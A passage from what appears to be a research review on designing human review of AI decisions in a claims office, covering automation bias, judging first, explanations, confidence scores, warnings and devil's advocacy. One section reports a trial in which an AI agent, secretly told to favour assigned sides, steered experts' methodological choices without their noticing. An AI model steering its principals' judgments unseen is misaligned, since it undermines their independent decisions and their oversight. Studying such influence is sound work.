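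Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all questions. Since people did so much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, and the averages in the table imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those questions. This estimate is rough and the drop could be chance, but a drop of that size matters a great deal to an office whose AI is rarely wrong. With a gain of 19 points on wrong outputs and a loss of 5 on correct ones, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. At the claims office's error rate of 4%, overall accuracy would gain 0.8 points from the wrong outputs and lose 4.8 from the correct ones.

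Participants rated the forcing screens as more complex than the screens that showed the AI's suggestion immediately. On average, they did not like the forcing screens significantly less, but when the AI was wrong, they performed best with the screens they liked and trusted least. If an office lets its reviewers vote on which screen to use, they may therefore choose the one on which they miss the most errors.

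Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing cut the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers worry that forcing widens the gap between the two groups, since only the high scorers improved significantly on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement. This widening is less clear for finding the ingredient, where both groups improved by a similar amount (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The high scorers also liked the forcing screens less than the ordinary ones, while the low scorers did not mind them.

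The session took about 15 minutes, and a bad choice of ingredient harmed nobody. Professionals who review real cases all day might think harder because more is at stake, or they might tire of the extra step.

### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested judging first in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They had 48 people with medical training, 18 of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before they heard each recording. The other half listened first, recorded a classification and how confident they were, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer.

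The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. During the experiment, its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, then 50%, then zero. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken down.

The physicians' and students' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall, and in the last block the group that did so scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers, these scores are also the share of the AI's errors that each group caught. The group that judged first therefore accepted 48% of the wrong classifications.

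With 24 people in each group, the reported spread of scores gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 points for the last-block gap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence against a large benefit, at least for this kind of task.

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants who judged first were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so many of them recorded the right answer and then replaced it. The physicians in the earlier experiment with a language model similarly gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one about a third of the time.

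Few participants realised the AI was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that it had become less reliable, and 37.5% reported a decline when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. A hospital's AI would rarely deteriorate this fast, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice. However, hospital physicians could also examine the patient and order another test. Everyone in the study saw the blocks in the same order, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the worsening AI from that of fatigue.

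Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI in the meal experiment but not in the heart-sound experiment. One plausible reason is that participants who disagreed with the meal AI had something to check. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant who had picked the rice could see that the AI had missed it. The heart-sound AI gave only "normal" or "abnormal", and replaying the recording could not show why it had reached that answer. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but a claims reviewer who disagrees with the AI will probably also need the screen to show something they can check beside the answer.

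### Forcing questions about an AI's plan

Some forcing steps ask a question after the AI has answered. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared such questions in a setting closer to office work, where 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. The researchers planted an error, such as a missing step, in each of three plans and carried it into the draft. Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to state the assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

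Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who were asked the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Answering both questions was not clearly better than answering one. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a forcing step by its popularity.

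A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, found the opposite, with the odds of accurate feedback 55% lower with the assumptions question than with no question. That analysis may contain an error. It ranks all four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, and it shows people being more accurate on the flawed plans, where the raw results show them being less accurate. Ghosh and colleagues may have swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback, in which case the adjusted analysis would favour the assumptions question. Until this is resolved, the experiment is a reason to word a forcing question carefully, but a poor basis for expecting any such question to beat a plain "Proceed" button.

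### Analysts whose agent took a side

Reviewers in these experiments could be right or wrong, but many decisions at work have more than one defensible answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial of whether experts still make such decisions themselves when an AI agent does the work. The full paper is *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. In the trial, 50 analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect from data each spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it.

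*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an analysis that involved four choices of method. Analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and compare farms' productivity levels, with adjustments, or their changes over time. They could also assess all the cooperative's members or only the enrolled farms, and weight farms equally or by production. For each analyst, a separate coin flip decided which side the agent would favour on each choice and on the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to alter the data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

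On the four choices of method, the analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so the coin flip moved the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller (17 points) and not statistically significant, but the choices of method had already done much to determine that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the four coin flips alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one.

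The trial came closest to testing a first judgment in cases where the analyst had already taken a side. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an account on a German AI site, 60% of these analysts switched when the agent disagreed. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when the agent agreed. That 60% is well below the overall figure of 86%, so taking a side may offer some protection. But the analysts chose when to take a side, and those who did may have cared more about the question. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst stated one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

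When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of the agent's influence, since most remembered their decisions accurately, and people persuaded by a good argument naturally give it as their reason. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, an organisation can no longer rely on a written justification to show that its author weighed the alternatives.

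Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also helped. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. For an organisation that wants more independent choices, it makes more sense to ask for the analyst's view at each choice than to take the agent away and lose that help.

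The effect may be a different size in ordinary use. The agent had instructions to take a side, the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience, although experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 analysts had started. But in a check that KIberblick describes, an agent without instructions to take a side still made the same five choices in 91% of runs. Ten teams that followed it could all reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

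### Labels that drift towards the AI

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a similar effect on simpler work, in which 410 online workers labelled texts on subjective questions. Some of them saw labels suggested by a language model, and they adopted these so often that their labels as a group came to resemble the model's. They worked no faster than those who saw no suggestions, but they felt more confident.

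The researchers then used the labels to score the models' own performance. Scores on some labels rose by as much as 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the reference answers came from people who had seen the suggestions. A claims office would make the same mistake if it treated every approved decision as correct and counted only the rest as AI errors. Judgments recorded before the AI's answer appears avoid this distortion, so they can help an office measure its AI's accuracy even when they do not improve the decision.

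### Why a first judgment gives way

Having the reviewer judge first addresses only the weak form of automation bias, in which the reviewer doesn't check the evidence, because a reviewer who has to decide alone must open the doctor's letter. It doesn't prevent the strong form, in which the reviewer checks the evidence but still defers to the AI. The reviewer can read the letter, decide to pay, see that the AI would refuse, and conclude that the AI knows better.

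That conclusion can be reasonable, as it was for the claims reviewer with no further evidence. A physician who classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly without help and believes the AI's stated accuracy of 96% should expect the AI to be right in 89% of their disagreements, if their mistakes are unrelated. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the physician is actually right in 75% of the disagreements, but can't tell this from any single one.

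A run of disagreements would reveal that the AI is less accurate than stated. In this example, the reviewer and the AI should disagree on 27% of recordings if the AI is as good as stated, on 50% if its accuracy has halved, and on 75% if it is always wrong. People going through cases one at a time don't seem to count disagreements. In the heart-sound experiment, participants lost confidence in their own first judgments sooner than they lost trust in the AI, even though those judgments were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Software that stores first judgments could count disagreements and warn a supervisor when they become unusually frequent.

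The participants also had no rule for resolving disagreements with the AI. Each had to decide without new evidence or anyone to consult. In a claims office, the easiest choice is often to adopt the AI's answer, since nobody is likely to question a decision when the reviewer and the AI agree.

### Locking the judgment and sending disagreements on

An office can lock the first judgment so that the reviewer cannot edit it after seeing the AI's answer. In a mild version, the reviewer may still submit a different final decision, but the original stays on file and the reviewer has to say which document prompted the change. In a strict version, the first judgment is final.

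A strict lock on the reviewer's first judgment protects against a failing AI, but by itself it also preserves the reviewer's mistakes when the AI is working well. In the last three blocks of the heart-sound study, participants' final answers were less accurate than their unaided ones, so holding them to their first judgments would have helped. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants' final answers were right 81% of the time, so they would have done best to accept all of the AI's answers.

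Sending disagreements to a third person avoids having to favour either the reviewer or the AI. The reviewer who decides 90% of claims correctly without the AI would disagree with it on 1,320 claims a month, and both would be wrong on another 40. If the third person settles a share p of the disputed claims correctly, the monthly number of wrong decisions is 40 + 1,320 × (1 − p). This is lower than the 400 the AI would get wrong alone only if p is above about 73%. If p is 90%, there would be 172 wrong decisions.

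Disputed claims are probably harder than average, so the third person needs something the first reviewer lacked, such as time to phone the applicant. The third person should also see both answers without being told which is the AI's, or they may defer to the AI too. Neither Schlicker and colleagues nor Buçinca and colleagues tested a lock or a third person, so an office should try both on a small scale first.

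### Judging first on selected cases

Having reviewers decide every claim from scratch would take 3,333 hours a month at 20 minutes each, four times the hours the office spends now. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the outcome. The queue of the 1,000 claims on which the AI is least certain is an obvious place to start, because it contains half of the AI's errors. The table assumes that reviewers are 90% accurate on both sets of claims.

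| | All 10,000 claims | 1,000 least certain claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 400 | 200 |
| Disagreements | 1,320 | 260 |
| Disagreements in which the reviewer is right | 360 (27%) | 180 (69%) |
| Hours needed to judge first | 3,333 | 333 |

Selecting claims saves time. It also gives a reviewer who disagrees with the AI good reason to hold firm, because in the selected queue, unlike over all claims, that reviewer is usually right. This advantage shrinks if the claims that confuse the AI also confuse people. If reviewers were 75% accurate on the selected claims, they would be right in only 43% of disagreements, and a third person would be worth the extra time. The selected queue's error rate of one in five is also close to the rate at which forcing began to help in the meal experiment, but that estimate is too rough to use as a threshold.

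The office should also have reviewers judge its random sample of confident claims before they see the AI's answers, so that the number of disagreements can reveal a new fault that causes confident errors.

Neither method identifies decisions like those in the analyst trial, where every option is defensible and the AI may be confident in all of them, so the organisation has to name these decisions in advance. In a claims office, one might be whether an applicant's illness excuses a late form. KIberblick recommends that people note which way they lean before they prompt the agent, and record which alternatives the agent proposed and which they examined themselves. Writing a sentence before seeing the AI's answer takes a minute, and such cases are few. Going by the trial, many reviewers who wrote one would still switch after seeing the AI's answer, but a supervisor could then see the change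 and ask why.

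## What to show beside the AI's answer

When a reviewer and the AI disagree, the reviewer needs information on the screen that can settle which of them is right. Designers have tried explanations, confidence scores, highlighted words, source links and warnings. Many of these displays make people accept more or fewer of the AI's answers regardless of whether the answers are right. A useful display helps reviewers catch more of the AI's errors without prompting so many challenges to correct answers that the office loses more than it gains. In the experiments so far, showing the original evidence without the AI's reasoning has come closest to doing this.

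### Explanations and source links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers and showed them a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Each chatbot answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three source links, both, or neither. The table shows the results converted into the two rates.

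| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False challenge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Source links | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and source links | 23% | 20% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone helped people accept more right answers and catch more wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links removed most of the improvement in catching wrong answers.

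With an AI as accurate as the claims office's, explanations would still have reduced total mistakes in this experiment, because participants who saw only the AI's answers rejected a third of the correct ones. The office's reviewers challenge only 5% of correct decisions, so they have much less to gain from agreeing more often, and a lower catch rate would still let more errors through.

Participants opened a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included links. Some took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility, but 45 wrote that they had rejected an answer because the linked pages contradicted it. The links were real and mostly accurate, which a working system can't always guarantee.

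A contradictory explanation can also expose an error. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations were contradictory, so the difference may be partly due to the particular questions.

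### When an explanation saves work

A reviewer can accept an explanation, check it, or ignore it and work through the file. Checking makes sense only if it takes less effort than redoing the work. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) cites earlier research in which people did not engage with explanations more complex than the task itself.

Suppose the AI refuses a sickness claim because "the medical evidence does not establish continuous incapacity". To check this, the reviewer has to read all the medical evidence. If the explanation is instead "the certificate on page 7 ends on 3 March and the claim starts on 10 March", the reviewer can open page 7 and compare two dates. In Lijo's model of review as a search, page references that halved the time needed to find an error would raise the catch rate of a 5-minute review from 25% to 44%.

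However, page references don't help reviewers find a document that the AI overlooked. They may even make reviewers less likely to find it, by leading them to check only the cited page.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that seeing the AI's two best answers helped people most when it left them less to check, for example by narrowing a long text down to one specific possibility. But on tedious questions, people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them. They also favoured the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

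An explanation that is hard to check can still persuade. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users may mistake this fluency for reliability. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's explanation after its prediction made participants more confident but no more accurate.

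### Evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the AI's evidence from its conclusions in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of amplified oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI). Online workers judged whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. One group had no help, and nine others saw different parts or arrangements of this output.

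The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, of which it judged 60.5% correctly. Workers who saw the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, disagreed with the fact-checker on 20.7% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 28.7% for workers without help. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. The quotations therefore reduced workers' false challenges without lowering the share of errors they caught.

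Adding the reasoning and verdict reduced false challenges further, to about 14%, but the catch rate fell significantly below that of workers with no help. The screens carried several warnings that the material might mislead, which did not prevent this. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, so the useful part seems to have been the AI's work in finding relevant passages. (One group saw the AI argue for both verdicts, an approach that belongs with devil's advocates.)

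When workers with the quotations judged these 280 sentences by majority vote and the AI judged the rest, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%. Accuracy was 89.3% when unaided workers filled the same role and 87.7% when the AI judged every sentence.

In a later round, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made the workers significantly less accurate. By then the workers were more practised, and their unaided accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. A claims office might therefore find that a screen that helps new staff makes experienced staff less accurate.

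People are more likely to read evidence if it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on public claims, with two evidence documents one click away in the same window. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants rarely opened links. The tasks in the two studies differed too much to attribute the whole difference to placement, but placement is easy to change.

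Written explanations again reduced checking. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. But overreliance did not differ significantly. Participants accepted 36% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39% with an ordinary one, and 32% with one that described the AI's uncertainty. Perhaps those who skipped a document had already read enough.

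### Confidence scores

A confidence score would help reviewers if it were low when the AI was wrong and prompted them to check more carefully. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 63% of verdicts with high certainty scores and 47% of those with low ones. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally likely to have a high score. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they relied on a score that couldn't help them identify the wrong verdicts.

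Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not protect people from the AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was fairly well calibrated: verdicts it gave with 80% confidence, for example, were right about 80% of the time. All 280 sentences in the main comparison had low scores, yet when the verdict was wrong, workers who saw it with its score did significantly worse than unaided workers.

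Calibration also varies between tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones when it judged whether someone was being deceptive. An office that wants to use a score should first check it against audited claims of each type. A score that passes is probably more useful for deciding which claims reach a reviewer than for showing to the reviewer, because the claims in an uncertain queue would all have similar scores.

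### Disclaimers, highlights and implicit answers

Bo and colleagues compared three displays in an experiment with 400 online participants. Each person answered two reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, then answered again. About half of the advice on the reasoning questions was wrong.

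One group saw the advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. Another saw it with the words the model had given a low probability highlighted in red or pink. A third received an implicit answer, which gave the argument but left participants to work out which option it supported. The table shows results for the reasoning questions, only for cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

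| Display | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% |
| Highlighted words | 62% | 48% |
| Implicit answer | 63% | 42% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to reject more of the correct advice. Those increases in wrong rejections could be due to chance, but if real, they would matter in a claims office. A reviewer who judges first disagrees with the AI 1,320 times a month. At the rates in the table, highlighting would make that reviewer hold firm on 65 more of the AI's errors and wrongly reject 134 more of its correct decisions.

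Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measured as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. The result was one of twelve such comparisons and was only just significant (p = 0.04), so it could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer did not improve the same measure for the bean estimates. Each participant saw it only four times, whereas a claims reviewer would see it 50 times a day. None of the displays significantly changed the accuracy of final answers.

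Highlighting may have done poorly because a model can have low confidence in its choice of word but high confidence in the fact, or high confidence in every word of a false sentence. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain advice, although the two were equally good.

### General and specific warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which lay participants played clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. The AI's suggestion was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, always those with one particular mix of colours. People could do this task well without help, so nobody needed to follow a wrong suggestion.

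In the first experiment, participants who had read that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong followed 13% of the wrong ones. Those who had read that 80% were correct followed 20%, and those with no accuracy information followed 29%. The difference between the first two groups, who had read the same information in different words, was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the share of wrong suggestions that participants followed from about 30% to 17%.

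The third experiment repeated the second and added a group without AI. This time the warning barely helped, with participants following 32% of wrong suggestions when they saw it and 35% when they didn't. People working without AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples. The warning didn't noticeably increase rejections of correct suggestions in any experiment, but an office can't rely on an effect that nearly disappeared when the same researchers repeated the test.

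In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They might have done better with a warning about the specific mix of colours on which the AI failed, but Vicente and Matute did not test one.

Other research gives some support for specific warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether users notice an AI's false statements, and reports the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. For example, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Cabrera and colleagues found that describing where an AI tended to fail improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task, though this is only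 one study.

The claims office could base such warnings on its audits. If the audits showed that the AI often misreads handwritten dates, a warning could appear next to the date only on files with a handwritten certificate. Reviewers might keep reading the warning because they would rarely see it. The office would have to remove it once the fault was fixed, or it would lead reviewers to challenge correct dates.

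### Right decisions with wrong reasons

An AI can reach the right decision for a bad reason, or support a wrong decision with a reason the reviewer likes. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to such mismatches. After using a questionnaire to establish each person's values, they showed 121 people three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's party or prepare for work. One adviser recommended the option the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

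In 40% of choices about which adviser to ask, participants picked the one that shared only their reasons, and they picked each of the others less often. This preference weakened when they imagined giving the advisers new tasks. They wanted no adviser in 12% of choices for a consultation, and in 38% when the adviser would act for them.

The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure how often people catch wrong ones. People may also have chosen an adviser who disagreed with them because they wanted to hear another view. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat agreement with an explanation as agreement with the decision. A reviewer might be drawn to a wrong refusal because its explanation appeals to something they care about, such as fairness to other claimants.

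A single "Approve" button covers both the AI's decision and its reason, so reviewers can't judge them separately. If the AI rightly refuses a claim but cites the wrong rule, the applicant receives a misleading letter and may appeal on the wrong point. Reviewers need a quick way to keep the decision and correct the reason.

### Buttons, defaults and effort

Button labels affect what reviewers focus on. In an early version of their study, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false, and the first three testers often focused on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted them to assess the AI, so they changed the options to "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research" and added a time limit. The next two testers paid more attention to the AI. This is weak evidence, because there were only five testers and the labels and time limit changed together. But the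 claims office wants reviewers to focus on the evidence, so "Pay" and "Refuse" are probably better labels than "Approve" and "Reject".

When participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment estimated numbers of beans, those given an implicit answer had to finish the calculation themselves before they could follow the advice. The share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. The extra effort seems to have made people follow the advice less without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

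Making rejection harder would presumably have the opposite effect. If approving takes one click and rejecting opens a two-page form, reviewers will probably reject fewer decisions, both correct and incorrect. Rejecting, amending and escalating should therefore take as few clicks as approving. An office that needs reasons for its records can offer a short list to choose from, as Warren and colleagues did when participants chose "Do more research". It should ask for a reason after approvals too.

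No option should be preselected. People often keep whatever is already chosen, so a reviewer who presses Enter on a preselected "Approve" may not have made a decision. The same problem arises if unopened claims go through automatically at the end of the day. Preselecting "Escalate" would avoid unconsidered approvals but could overload the senior staff who handle escalations. The experiments described here did not vary the preselected option or the number of clicks needed to disagree, so this advice has less support than the advice about evidence.

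### Evidence the AI did not write

If the AI misreads a doctor's letter, its summary of the letter will contain the same mistake, so a reviewer who compares the decision with the summary will find that they match. The screen should therefore show the letter itself. Jain and colleagues' quotations were useful partly because the system guaranteed that they appeared word for word on the web page. Kim and colleagues' links led to pages that the chatbot had not written.

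The AI can still select evidence that favors its answer. An ordinary file index, which does not depend on the AI's judgment, could list the documents the AI did not cite. For facts such as earnings, the office could show a record from the employer or tax authority beside the figure the AI used.

### The claims-office screen, before and after

Suppose the AI proposes refusing a sickness claim because the medical certificate expired a week before the claim began. The table shows how the office might redesign the screen.

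| Before | After | Finding behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent paragraph justifies the refusal | One line gives the two dates and links to the certificate on page 7 | Explanations lowered the catch rate from 22% to 17%, while source links raised it to 32% |
| The documents are in another system | Key quotations and the original documents are in the same window | Quotations cut false challenges from 29% to 21% without lowering the catch rate |
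| "94% confident" appears beside the decision | The office uses the score only to choose claims for review | People followed certainty scores that had no connection with accuracy |
| "AI can make mistakes" appears on every claim | A warning about handwritten dates appears only where there is one | A general warning worked in one experiment and barely helped when repeated |
| "Approve" is preselected, and rejecting opens a form | "Pay", "Refuse", "Correct the reason" and "Escalate" take one click each, with none preselected | Extra effort made people follow both good and bad advice less often |

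For claims that reviewers judge first, the AI's decision and its one-line reason stay hidden until the reviewer records a judgment. The quotations and documents are visible from the start.

In this file, the list of uncited documents includes a second letter from the doctor, which extends the certificate by three weeks and which the reviewer can open with one click. The one-line reason on the new screen is accurate about page 7, so a reviewer who checked only that page would still refuse the claim.

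## Appointing a devil's advocate, human or AI

A colleague assigned to argue for paying the sickness claim would have a reason to read past page 7, and would probably find the doctor's second letter. This colleague would be a devil's advocate, a person or program told to argue against the favoured answer, whatever their own view. Assigned critics seem to help groups that would otherwise hear no objection, but they help less than people who really disagree. Language models can now write an objection to every decision for almost nothing, but most of those objections would be wrong because most of the AI's decisions are right.

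### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

The role comes from the Catholic Church. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that from 1587 a devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by calling the reported miracles fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, a critic who had already called her a fraud, to argue against her.

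*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* uses the term "expert approach" for basing an organisation's strategy on analyses and proposals from staff experts. Management researchers proposed the devil's advocate as an improvement on this approach. The devil's advocate criticises the proposal, and the people in charge then keep, change or drop it. A claims reviewer is in a similar position to an organisation using the expert approach, with one finished proposal from the AI and nobody arguing for an alternative.

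Dialectical inquiry also requires someone to argue for a complete rival plan. Cosier, a management researcher, calls this the fundamental difference between the two methods, and suggests that groups might get the benefits without a rival plan. The difference matters even when the only choices are to pay or refuse, and an argument against refusing is therefore an argument for paying. A devil's advocate can attack a refusal with general doubts about the medical evidence, but someone making the full case for payment has to show that the applicant was entitled to it on 10 March, and so has to look for the second letter.

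Both methods are meant to stop groups from settling too early on an answer that most members already like. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect facts that only one member has. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus in which 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information. When the experimenters divided the important facts among the members, only 18% did.

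### Evidence for assigning the role

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk as evidence that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both raise the quality of group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, conclude from earlier research that both methods do better than an unchallenged expert proposal. Neither conclusion shows that the disagreement itself helps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the methods also structure the discussion, which might improve decisions even if nobody objected.

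In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) tested devil's advocacy in teams whose members each held a different clue to the best solution. Teams with an advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues recommend the method only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking, though those teams may need it least.

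### Identical arguments, sincere or assigned

Nemeth has doubted the method for years, and tested it by keeping the dissenter's arguments the same and changing only the reason for making them. In the first experiment, participants sat behind partitions in groups of four and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering, but the messages they saw from other members were prewritten. All participants favoured less than $150,000. In some groups, one member argued for a much larger sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

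Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had heard exactly the same arguments from a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held. If reviewers react this way, an assigned objection could make them more confident in a wrong refusal.

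One possible explanation was that people didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, using a management problem that groups discussed for eight rounds. An accomplice of the experimenters typed the same script in every group that had a dissenter. In one version the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the others the accomplice was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to be the opposite of the script, or known to match it.

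Participants who faced the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than those in any of the three devil's advocate groups. Those three groups did about equally well, whether the advocate was known to believe the argument or to reject it. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a debate with a devil's advocate as an exercise because they cannot change the mind of someone who is playing a part.

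*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how far each group looked for information that supported the option it favoured. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly by making members less confident.

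### Weaker, but probably not useless

Assigned dissent could still help people catch mistakes, which these experiments didn't measure. Nemeth and colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, and the 2002 experiment measured the search for information. Because Nemeth used identical scripts, her experiments isolate the effect of conviction, but they leave out facts that an advocate might find and nobody else would mention. Interviewed by Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth doubts that such information matters much. Waddell and colleagues' experiment, in which each team member had a clue that the others lacked, suggests that it sometimes does. A letter that extends the certificate is just as relevant if the person who points it out would have refused the claim.

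Assigned and real dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action declined in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and an assigned devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made it easier for the member who disagreed to keep saying so.

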